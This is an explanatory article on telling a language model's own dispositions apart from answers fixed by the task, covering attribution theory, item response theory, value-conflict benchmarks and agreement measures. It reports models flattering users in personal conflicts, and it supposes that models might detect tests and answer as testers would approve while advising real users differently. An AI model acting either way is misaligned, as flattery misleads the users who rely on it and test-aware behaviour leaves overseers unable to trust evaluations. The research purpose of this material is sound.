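# Separating a model's own dispositions from answers fixed by the task

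## What an answer can reveal about the model that gave it

Developers, researchers and regulators learn what a particular language model is like mostly by asking it questions and studying the answers, for example to see whether it flatters its users or favors money over other goods. Many answers don't help with this. When the facts or the instructions leave only one sensible reply, any competent model will give it, so the reply is hardly any evidence about the model. Evaluators who want to say that a model has certain values, or that it can describe itself accurately, first have to separate behavior specific to that model from behavior any model would show.

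*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported that models can learn to predict features of their own answers. Readers in an online discussion objected that this might involve no introspection at all. Felix Binder, a cognitive scientist and alignment researcher, replied that it depends on the behavior. In his examples, a model's answer about the capital of France reflects nothing specific to that model, while whether it would advise a business to charge subscription fees arguably does. A model that could work out its own answer to the second question might learn from it that it leans toward making money.

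The advice to charge fees may not show that the model leans toward money. Perhaps every model on the market would give the same advice. Perhaps the prompt described a business that will run out of cash next month and whose owner refuses to carry advertising, in which case a model with no leaning toward money would also recommend fees. Or the model might have advised the opposite if the evaluator had asked again a minute later. To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator needs more than this one answer, as well as some basic terms.

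### Items, samples and training

An evaluation is a set of *items*. Each item is a question or scenario for the model, together with a rule for scoring the reply. For a factual item, the rule is usually whether the reply is correct. For the subscription item, it might be whether the reply recommends the option that brings in more money. This is a *value-relevant property*, meaning a feature of the answer that bears on what the model favors. Evaluators often group similar items into a *condition* and report one rate for the group. For example, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how easily models give in to users. Each condition was one subject from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back.

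Measuring a rate requires *repeated sampling*. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces this randomness but doesn't always remove it. Binder noted in the same discussion that OpenAI's models gave varying output even at temperature zero. Evaluators therefore ask the same question several times and count the answers. Blandfort and Pawar did this, and when a model had to compare two options, they also swapped the order, because a model that picks whichever option comes first can otherwise appear to have an opinion.

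Models acquire their habits in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. In *post-training*, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on ratings that people or other models give to its replies. This stage shapes much of the model's manner, caution and apparent preferences. Models from different developers can differ because the developers make different choices in post-training. They can also share habits that no fact about the world requires, because developers borrow one another's methods and build for similar customers.

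### Fixed by the task, shared, or specific to one model

A *task-determined answer* is one that any competent model would give because facts, logic or the instructions fix it. An example is answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Similarly, if a model is told to choose the cheapest of three suppliers, its choice shows that it can follow instructions and compare prices, but not whether it prefers to save money.

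A *disposition* is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. When all the models under comparison share a disposition, it is easy to mistake the result for an answer fixed by the task, because in both cases the models respond alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models, when asked for a metaphor about time, gave nearly the same sentence, in which time is a river that carries us along. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from three companies, collecting 50 replies from each and using a language model to label what each reply compared time to. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% used a river. Others used a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, so the task did not require a river.

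The river result is narrower than the word "hivemind" suggests. Metaphors for time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and neither team collected metaphors from people, who may well compare time to a river too. But it is enough here that most replies agree when no fact requires them to.

A shared disposition can also matter much more than a stock metaphor. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that every poster in this set was in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases on average. On a broader set of requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models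 did so much more often. Stanford's news report on the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), adds that every model affirmed users more often than people did. Without the human verdicts, an evaluator would see only that the models broadly agree and might wrongly conclude that the posts call for a sympathetic reply. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the tendency may be so common because developers have little incentive to train it away, since participants in their experiments preferred and trusted the flattering replies.

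The *model-specific* part of an answer is what remains after an evaluator removes everything that models share. Caution seems to be an example. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters and a second, independent rating procedure scored how guarded each model's behavior was, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63 across the 25 models. A correlation that high would be unlikely if the models were equally guarded and the raters were responding to chance variation in a few replies.

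A single behavior usually combines these components. Models as a group affirm users too readily, but some do it more than others, and the 51% average measures only the shared tendency. Assigning a whole behavior to one category is therefore a mistake. An evaluation of flattery in a given model should estimate how much of it any other assistant would also show.

Two models that answer a prompt differently do not necessarily have different dispositions, because a single model's answers can also vary. Binder gave an illustration with invented numbers, in which a model answers a prompt with "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "fox" 10%. If this model is asked twice, the chance that both answers match is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so its two answers will differ 54% of the time. An evaluator who asks two models once each, and gets "dog" from one and "cat" from the other, could have gotten the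 same pair by asking one model twice. Showing a difference between the models requires enough samples to reveal a gap between their answer probabilities, which takes many.

### Kelley's three checks

Social psychologists faced this problem earlier, when explaining people's behavior. They asked, for example, whether John laughs at a comedian because of John or because of the comedian. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people decide this roughly as an experimenter would, by looking at what the response varies with. He named three kinds of information. *Consensus* is whether other people respond the same way to the same thing, *distinctiveness* is whether the person responds this way only to that thing, and *consistency* is whether the person responds this way whenever, and however, the thing comes up.

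McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the scheme with a questionnaire given to Yale undergraduates. Each item described an event, such as John laughing at a comedian, and gave one statement of each of the three kinds of information. The students then chose whether the event was caused by something about John, the comedian, the circumstances, or a combination. All three kinds of information affected their choices. The statements about John apply quite directly to models.

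| Information | Statement about John | Check on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Almost everyone who hears the comedian laughs | Give the same item to other models and compare their answers |
| Distinctiveness | John laughs at almost no other comedian | Give the model other items that pose the same kind of choice |
| Consistency | John has almost always laughed at this comedian | Sample the item repeatedly, then reword it and reorder the options |

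Suppose a model recommends subscription fees across repeated samples and rewordings, and also picks the profitable option in questions about late charges and severance pay, while most other models do not. In Kelley's theory, this pattern of high consistency, low distinctiveness and low consensus points to a cause in the person, which here means a disposition specific to the model. If the answer flips with the order of the options, consistency is low and the evaluator should suspect the circumstances, which here are accidents of prompting and sampling. A model might also be alone in recommending subscription fees every time, yet not favor the profitable option on any other item. Its stable peculiarity is about subscriptions, so "wealth-seeking" would be the wrong name for it.

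We try to identify the cause of a behavior correctly so that we can predict other behavior. In McArthur's example, a guest takes three helpings of dessert. Someone who attributes this to the guest's appetite will expect the guest to take large portions of other foods, while someone who attributes it to the dessert will expect the guest to ask for the recipe. Someone who calls a model wealth-seeking is likewise predicting how it will respond to items it has not yet been given.

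Kelley's scheme needs one change before evaluators can rely on it. If nearly everyone in an audience laughs, it is reasonable to conclude that the comedian is funny, because the audience members have different backgrounds. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text and then go through similar post-training, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the item. High consensus among models fits a task-determined answer and a shared disposition equally well. To tell which is the case, the evaluator has to look outside the models, either by checking whether the facts and instructions really exclude the alternatives or by asking people, as Cheng and colleagues did with their Reddit verdicts.

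McArthur also conceded that because the questionnaire included all three kinds of information, it could not show whether the students would have looked for any of it unprompted. Someone who reads a single striking transcript from one model is worse off than those students, because the transcript contains none of this information.

### What goes wrong when a test mixes them

An invented test has 100 items. Ninety are easy factual questions, which every model in the example answers correctly unless stated otherwise. The other ten are business dilemmas with a more profitable and a less profitable option. Model A takes the more profitable option in all ten dilemmas, and model B takes it in none.

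An evaluator wants to know whether A understands its own tendencies and has it forecast its answers to all 100 items. Even if A has no idea how it handles the 10 dilemmas, it can forecast the correct answer on each of the 90 factual items and toss a coin on the rest, and it will be right about 95 times in 100. If it got every dilemma wrong, it would still score 90. Self-knowledge can therefore affect the score only between 90 and 100, and 95% accuracy may look like good self-knowledge even though A could get it by guessing on every dilemma.

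Comparisons between models go wrong in the same way. A and B give the same answer on 90 of the 100 items, so they look nearly interchangeable by overall agreement, although they give opposite answers on all ten dilemmas, the only items that depend on values. A third model, C, shares A's preference for profit on all ten dilemmas but is a little weaker and gets 12 of the factual items wrong. C agrees with A on only 88 items, so by this measure B is more similar to A than C is, despite having the opposite values.

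Removing the ninety facts helps, but it leaves a very small test. Someone who predicts ten two-way choices by tossing a coin will get eight or more right about one time in eighteen, so the evaluator needs more dilemmas and more samples of each.

Even with the factual items removed, the remaining answers can still reflect what models have in common. In a variation of the example, other models nearly always take the profitable option in eight of the dilemmas and decline it in two, while the model under test takes it in all ten. A forecaster who knows how AI assistants usually behave but has never heard of this model will get eight of the ten dilemmas right, and 98 of the original 100 items. Knowledge of this particular model would make a difference on only the other two.

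Real evaluations vary widely in how closely they resemble this example. Blandfort and Pawar observe that self-knowledge "can only predict behavior that varies with the model". For nine evaluations, they estimated the share of reliably measurable variation in a model's behavior that the other models' average does not explain. The share was about 0.04 on a test of capability, where models largely find the same subjects hard, and reached about 0.97 on tests of whether models acting as agents keep to a policy. The estimates depend on which models are compared, and Blandfort and Pawar use them to rank evaluations rather than as exact quantities, but the gap between the extremes is too wide for the choice of models to explain. If a model fails to predict its own peculiarities on the capability test, that reveals little about its self-knowledge because there are so few to predict. The same failure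 on the policy tests would reveal more.

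## Choosing questions and the features of answers to score

An evaluator who wants to find what is specific to one model needs questions that different models answer differently. Finding out what the model favors also requires scoring a feature of the answer that relates to values. A test can easily meet only one of these requirements.

Binder and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can, so they picked datasets that would draw varied answers from different models. They scored very different features of those answers. In one task, the model continued a list of animals, and they scored the second letter of its reply. In another, the model read that a business could raise its prices and chose between raising them and calling the increase unnecessary. They scored whether it took the wealth-seeking option. A third task used exam questions,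 such as where the oxygen from photosynthesis comes from, and they scored whether the model's choice was one of two given options. These examples, together with refusals of harmful requests, fill a two-by-two grid.

| | Models give different answers | Nearly all models answer alike |
|---|---|---|
| **The scored property bears on values** | Whether the model takes the wealth-seeking option | Whether the model refuses an obviously harmful request |
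| **The scored property does not** | The second letter of the animal it names | Which option it marks on an easy factual question |

If one model says "otter" and another says "lion", the second letters differ, and they may differ every time. That could help someone tell the two models apart, but it doesn't show what either model favors. Of the four, only the wealth-seeking choice can reveal a value on which models differ.

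An item's place in the grid depends on the scoring rule as well as the question, so even a well-written dilemma is wasted if the evaluator scores the wrong feature of the answer. For example, if a model explains its pricing advice in a paragraph, an evaluator could score the recommendation or the second letter of the paragraph.

Refusals are important for safety, but they often vary little between models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared 77 models on Anthropic Red Team, which contains 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, and 67 of the models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Only 19 models exceeded 95% on HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and none did on AIR-Bench 2024, which spreads adversarial prompts over 314 kinds of risk. So an evaluator can get more variation in refusals by making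 the requests harder to judge or resist.

Differences between models' answers may not reflect the disposition they seem to, though. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless requests that merely looked harmful. The models therefore differ partly in their general readiness to refuse. An evaluator who scored only the harmful requests might mistake that readiness for a special concern about harm.

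Tests of social bias can have a similar problem. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found that 81% of one Llama 2 model's responses were biased, against 40% for a much smaller model of the same family. The paper suggests that the larger model may put too much weight on following instructions, and so picks an option whenever the prompt demands one, even if both are biased. If so, the score partly measures how readily the model follows instructions, and adding a "neither" option would help to show how much.

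### How much one item can reveal

Designers of exams have a standard way to calculate how much an item contributes, called *item response theory*. Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both used its two-parameter logistic model. For a business dilemma, this model gives the probability P that a language model takes the profitable option:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is how strongly the language model leans toward profit. The *difficulty* b is the value of θ at which a model takes the profitable option half the time. It is very low for a dilemma where profit means sending an invoice on time, since almost any model will send it, and high for one where profit means dismissing a sick employee. The *discrimination* a is how sharply the probability of taking the profitable option rises as θ passes b.

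The *Fisher information* of an item measures how precisely an answer to it locates θ. For this model it is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and 0.0099 when P is 0.99, so an item at P = 0.99 carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as an equally discriminating item at P = 0.5. The standard error of the estimated leaning is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. If the discrimination a is 1, 25 items give a standard error of 0.4 at P = 0.5 and 2 at P = 0.99. Evaluators usually set the scale so that the leanings of different models have a standard deviation of about 1, so an error of 2 is too large for the estimate to be useful. Matching the precision of the 25 items at P = 0.5 would take about 630 items at P = 0.99.

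A near fifty-fifty split in answers isn't enough reason to choose an item. If every model picks at random between the two answers to a badly worded dilemma, P is 0.5 regardless of θ, so the item has zero discrimination and provides no information about θ.

Raising an item's discrimination, a, can reduce the information it provides about a model whose level is far from the item's difficulty. For a fixed P, doubling a quadruples the information, but for such a model a larger a also pushes P closer to 0 or 1. If θ is 3 units above b, raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the information from about 0.045 to 0.010. An item that separates middling models very well may therefore provide little information about a model at the extreme, so adaptive tests choose each next item according to the answers so far.

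Spagliardi and colleagues point out that the fitted scale can still separate models with nearly the same raw scores. Among the 67 models above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, estimates of θ ran from 1.19 to 6.06. The order near the ceiling may well be right, but it depends on very few answers. A model that scores 0.999 on 1,000 items has failed only one, and its exact place at the top depends on that failure.

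Estimates of how much information an item provides are also unreliable. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a study of uncertainty in such models, ranked benchmark items once using the single best estimate of each item's parameters and once using an average over plausible values. The two rankings correlated at +0.28 for models at the 25th percentile of ability and at −0.40 for those at the 75th. An evaluator who picks the "most informative" items may therefore pick quite different ones depending on the estimation method. The logistic model also assumes that one number describes where the tested model stands, and researchers have had to extend it to handle tendencies as well as abilities.

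### Value tests on which every model looks the same

Published value tests often include questions that almost any assistant would answer the same way, such as whether fairness is good. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "fairness should be promoted" with "overworking should be allowed", on which models are more likely to disagree.

Researchers gave four models from the United States, Europe and China several existing tests based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include power, tradition and universalism (roughly, concern for everyone's welfare). The Schwartz Value Survey, a questionnaire written for people, produced very similar profiles for all four models. ValueBench distinguished the ten values but not the models. On ValueDCG, the scores were close together. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same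 result from a static test of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

Both teams find such agreement implausible, partly because the models come from different countries. This is a weak reason, since models with such similar training may really share many values. The profiles themselves are better evidence against the questionnaire, because power and universalism have similar weight in them, although Schwartz's theory treats the two as opposed. The same models also differed from one another when the researchers asked them other questions.

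Yao and colleagues built Value Compass, an online platform that writes new questions as models change. It searches for questions that maximize a weighted sum of two quantities, which correspond closely to the two requirements in the grid. The first is how far the models' value profiles diverge on the question. The second is how much the replies reveal about values, which keeps the search away from neutral questions such as scientific ones.

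For the divergence, Yao and colleagues suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average over models. For example, if one model expresses a concern for security with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the divergence is about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. If both express it with the same probability, whether 0.9 or 0.5, the divergence is zero. Two models whose replies vary in the same way therefore don't count as different, provided that the evaluator knows their probabilities and isn't estimating them from only one or two replies.

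AdAEM uses the same divergence but adds a different second term to handle leading questions. A question can express a value, for instance by asking whether new teaching methods might undermine "time-tested practices", and a model may just echo that value. The second term scores a question higher when models' answers express values that the question doesn't.

The search began with 1,535 general questions. At each step, an algorithm picked a promising topic and four inexpensive models helped to rewrite its questions. The new questions were scored by how differently a panel of nine models, including those four, answered them, and the search then favored topics that scored well. Duan and colleagues used the resulting 12,310 questions to compare 16 models. They also found that the top questions covered fewer topics as the search continued, so a longer search gives larger differences on a narrower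 range of subjects.

To check that the scores follow values, they instructed o3-mini to favor a particular value. Its score on that value rose by 31%, and its scores on opposing values fell by 58%. This is good evidence that the test detects a value when a model has been told to express it. It is weaker evidence that score differences between models without such instructions reflect their values, because those differences could also come from how many reasons each model tends to list. AdAEM counts the values in a model's reasons whichever side the model takes, so a longer list gives more chances to score.

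The final AdAEM score is a win rate against other models, which works for ranking them but doesn't show how much they differ. A model that mentions tradition slightly more than the others on every question could win nearly every comparison, and a reader might wrongly conclude from its score that it strongly favors tradition.

### Setting two values against each other

Another way to avoid answers that everybody endorses is to make the model choose between conflicting values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten models this way, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and collected 40 questionnaire answers and 1,440 responses to value conflicts from each. The largest study of this kind is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025).

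Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. For each pair, they had language models write a user request whose answer could not fully satisfy both values. In one request, the user asks for a punchy paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut its computing costs by half, with no caveats. Here, doing the task as asked conflicts with doing what is good for the business.

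Many of the first drafts were too mild to force a choice, so the researchers had each request rewritten twice, once leaning strongly toward one value and once toward the other. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios. About 300,000 of these were distinct enough that models behaved differently on even the most similar pairs.

Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 answered each scenario: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To score the answers, the researchers first had Claude 4 Opus write strategies for each of the two values, ranging from extreme opposition (0) through neutrality (3) to extreme favor (6). A judge model then matched every answer to the closest strategy on each scale. They used this method because asking a model directly for a number gave unreliable scores.

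The judge saw all twelve answers side by side, labeled with the names of the models. It might have exaggerated contrasts between neighboring answers, or scored a Claude answer partly on Claude's reputation. Hiding the names and presenting answers one at a time would have been safer, though more expensive.

The disagreement on a scenario is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

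D = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2)

If six models score 1 on some value and six score 5, the mean is 3 and every score is 2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 2.0. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, so this case qualifies. Any scenario that meets that threshold must include at least two models whose scores differ by 3 points or more.

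The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose eleven models score 3 and one scores 6. The mean is 3.25, and the average squared distance from it is (11 × 0.25² + 2.75²) / 12 = 0.6875, so the standard deviation is about 0.83. If the other value shows no more spread than this, the scenario falls well short of the threshold, even though one model went to the extreme while the others stayed neutral. When eleven models agree exactly, the twelfth has to be 6 points away for that value to reach the threshold, since a gap of 5 points gives a standard deviation of only 1.38.

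That matters because a model that stands alone is the clearest case of a model-specific disposition. Zhang and colleagues used a separate rule to find such cases, flagging an answer if it differed by at least 4 points from those of at least 9 of the other 11 models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were flagged most often. In their examples, Grok tended to go along with requests that other models declined, while Claude declined requests that other models treated as harmless. Even this rule misses a model that scores 6 when the other eleven are neutral, because no score on the scale is more than 3 points from neutral.

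D also has the opposite weakness, because it uses only one score per model. Suppose twelve identical models are each equally likely to score 1 or 5 on a value whenever they answer. The standard deviation will reach 1.5 if at least three models get each score, which happens about 96% of the time. The scenario would almost certainly count as high disagreement, even though all twelve models have the same disposition.

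At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed in more than 70,000. After thinning out similar scenarios, the researchers kept 43,960 with high disagreement among all twelve models. They also found 26,295 with high disagreement among OpenAI's five models alone, so models from the same developer can also answer differently.

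On the high-disagreement scenarios, models from the same developer often resembled one another. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Differences in "business effectiveness" did not consistently follow developer, but some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. The researchers asked Claude 4 Opus which values each model expressed *distinctively* compared with the rest, and only on scenarios already chosen for disagreement, so a value that Claude and Gemini both hold strongly could be nearly absent from the counts.

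The study mainly aimed to find faults in the written rules that developers use to train models, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec, and took the majority verdict. In a random sample of scenarios, the judges faulted all five answers 1.1% of the time, counting unclear cases as faults. The figure was 5.1% where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. It ranged from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

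If five models take different approaches and all of them break the rules, the rules may well be impossible to follow. In response to a request about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges faulted both for not being objective. But at least one answer was acceptable in about nine out of ten of the scenarios where the models disagreed most. Disagreement makes a fault in the rules more likely, but most disagreements must have some other cause.

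### What selecting on disagreement costs

Keeping only the items that divide models makes a test shorter and more sensitive, but it also makes the differences between models look larger than they are. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of choosing the profitable option on each of 1,000 dilemmas. If an evaluator samples each model ten times per dilemma, then on about 115 dilemmas one model will, by chance, choose the profitable option at least four more times than the other. An evaluator who kept only those dilemmas would report gaps of 40 percentage points or more between two models with identical tendencies.

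Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this kind of inflation. They split their models at random into two halves, fitted the logistic model to each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. This happens because an item can happen to divide a small group of models perfectly, which makes its estimated discrimination grow without limit. When the researchers added assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values, the items kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

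Real differences can also mislead if the evaluator forgets how the items were chosen. Suppose two models agree on 900 of 1,000 dilemmas, both taking the profitable option in 450 of them. On the remaining 100, model A takes it 80 times and model B 20 times. The gap is 60 percentage points on those 100 dilemmas but only 6 points over all 1,000, where A takes the profitable option 530 times and B 470. Both figures are correct, but only the 6-point gap measures how different the models would seem to someone who brought them the whole range of problems.

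Selecting questions on which models differ also discards the behavior they share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models scored alike, which is reasonable when the aim is to compare models. A developer who wants to know whether its model flatters people needs to keep such items, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested on the Reddit conflicts all tended to flatter. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers interpreted as a breach of the Model Spec's rule that no topic is off limits. Whether or not that interpretation is fair, a search for disagreement would have missed this example.

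Finally, items that divide models are often ambiguous. In one scenario, a user asks for a viral meme to attract teenagers to vaping. Some models refused, and others produced a meme about quitting. Neither answer gives the user what they asked for, and both could come from the same concern for teenagers' health. The models may differ only in how they handle a request they won't fulfill, in which case it would be wrong to record a conflict over values.

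### Fresh samples and an unselected comparison set

An evaluator can avoid the inflation from lucky draws by using one batch of answers to choose the items and estimating the differences only from new answers to the same items. Real differences would still appear in the new answers, but for the two identical models above, ten new samples on each of the 115 selected dilemmas would show an average gap of about zero in the direction first observed.

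To find out whether the items would separate other models, the evaluator has to choose them with one group of models and test them on another. Fresh answers from the first group can't show this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method when they built short versions of their benchmarks. They chose items using 75% of the models and tested them on the remaining 25%, repeating this with 20 random splits. An evaluator who is testing a particular model should leave it out of the group used to choose the items, because otherwise its own oddities would influence which items it is tested on.

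The evaluator also needs a comparison set drawn at random from all the original items and scored in the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each short test with 100 random sets of the same length. For refusal strictness, their 25 chosen items estimated the models' full scores with a typical error of 0.047, against 0.062 for random items. For a second trait, called contextual harm, the errors were 0.065 and 0.067, so selection barely helped. With 50 items per benchmark, random choice did at least as well as adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks.

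For a claim about values, the random set also shows what the models share and how often they differ. If testing is expensive, the evaluator can test every contested item and a random sample of the others, then weight the results. In the example of 1,000 dilemmas, the evaluator could use all 100 contested ones and a random 100 of the 900 on which the models agree, counting each one in the second group nine times. The weighted results estimate the true rates of 53% and 47%.

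The random set is only as representative as the collection it comes from. Zhang and colleagues compared their high-disagreement scenarios with a random sample of all their scenarios, but language models had written all of these to force a conflict between values. Differences on that sample are therefore weak evidence of how often the twelve models would differ on ordinary requests. To measure that, an evaluator would have to draw the comparison set from real use.

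None of this fixes an ambiguous item, which can divide models just as reliably the second time. Someone has to read the selected items and several of the answers, then decide what the models are disagreeing about. It helps to write down the value-relevant property, and what would count as showing it, before looking at which model gave which answer. For the vaping meme, the scorer might ask whether the reply would help sell vapes to teenagers. Refusals and memes about quitting would then get the same score, and the item would drop out of the contested set unless some model had written the advertisement.

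## Choosing comparison models and interpreting their agreement

Suppose an evaluator gives twenty assistants the same business dilemma and they all recommend subscription fees. Whether this reveals anything about what the models favor depends on why they agree.

### Six reasons for agreement

The facts or the instructions may settle the question, for example if the business will close without fees. This is the only one of the six reasons that makes an answer task-determined.

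The models may have learned the habit from the same text, such as business blogs that praise subscriptions. Similar post-training can also produce it, for example if several developers reward confident commercial advice.

One model may also have learned from another's outputs, which developers call *distillation*. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a deliberate case, in which DeepSeek trained its V3-0324 chat model on the outputs of a related reasoning model. It can also happen by accident, when text written by one model ends up in another's training data. *Artificial Hivemind* lists this as a possible reason models from different companies write alike, but developers publish too little about their training for anyone to check.

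Models sometimes agree by chance. If twenty models each chose at random between two options, any two of them would agree on half the items on average, but all twenty would agree on only about one item in 500,000.

Finally, the models may detect that they are being tested, because a dilemma with tidy facts and two labeled options looks like an exam question. A model might give the answer that a tester would approve of, then advise a real customer differently. If all twenty models do this, they agree on the test but may not agree in ordinary use.

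### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, then

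expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

For two models that are each 90% accurate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 87% of questions, their similarity is (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28. On 1,000 questions, independent models would disagree on about 180, while these two disagree on 130, which is about 28% fewer. Both are wrong on 35 questions, compared with about 10 for independent models.

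The same 87% agreement would be much more surprising for two models with 50% accuracy. Their expected agreement is only 0.5, so their similarity is 0.74.

Error consistency has a flaw. If one model says that the capital of France is Lyon and another says Marseille, they count as agreeing, because both are wrong. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts a match only when both models choose the same option. For questions with n options, expected agreement becomes

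a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

With four options, the two 90% models have an expected agreement of about 0.813. If they choose the same wrong option on 20 of their 35 shared errors, they match on 855 of the 1,000 questions, and their CAPA is about 0.22.

CAPA can also use the probabilities models give each option. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. If the models give the first of two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is the chance that the two models' sampled answers would match. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. In the formula for expected agreement, each model's average probability on the correct option replaces its accuracy.

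CAPA works less well for comparing dispositions. Suppose two models both give 0.5 to each of two options on every question. They behave identically, but their sampled answers match only half the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so their CAPA is zero, the same as for unrelated models. To find out whether two models have the same tendencies, an evaluator should compare their probabilities directly, for instance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero here because the probabilities are identical.

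Value dilemmas have no correct answer, so there is no accuracy to put into the formula. The evaluator could instead use each model's overall rate of choosing the profitable option. If both choose it 90% of the time, the expected agreement is again 0.82. But the correction then removes the models' shared leaning toward profit, so a similarity of zero would mean only that their exceptions to it are unrelated. The evaluator should report the two 90% rates alongside the similarity score.

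CAPA also assumes that a model's errors spread evenly over the wrong options, but some models favor certain positions in a list. Suppose two models, when wrong, each choose the same one position 60% of the time and two others 20% each. By chance, they will match on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the questions both get wrong, instead of the third expected from an even spread. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves how often the model picks each position, and counting how many matches remain.

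### Agreement on wrong answers

Wrong answers help show what models share, because the facts can't explain why two models choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong.

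On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. When 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, their errors relative to human ratings were also correlated.

Models matched more often when both were more accurate. On HELM, the fitted match rate was about 13 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same developer added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about 5 points and having the same developer about 7. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was also higher among the more accurate models.

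A majority of models can be wrong together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An evaluator who used the majority's answers as the key would mark the best model wrong on many questions it had answered correctly.

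However, matching errors don't always come from a shared mistake. When an event that everyone reasonably thought unlikely happens, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This may explain some of the 0.77 average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports between forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Surprise alone may not explain all of it, because the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

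Differences in question difficulty can also make independent models look similar. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of the questions correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Both are 75% accurate on average, so we would expect them to agree on 62.5% of questions by chance. They agree on 75% on average, which gives an error consistency of 0.33, even though their answers are independent among questions of equal difficulty.

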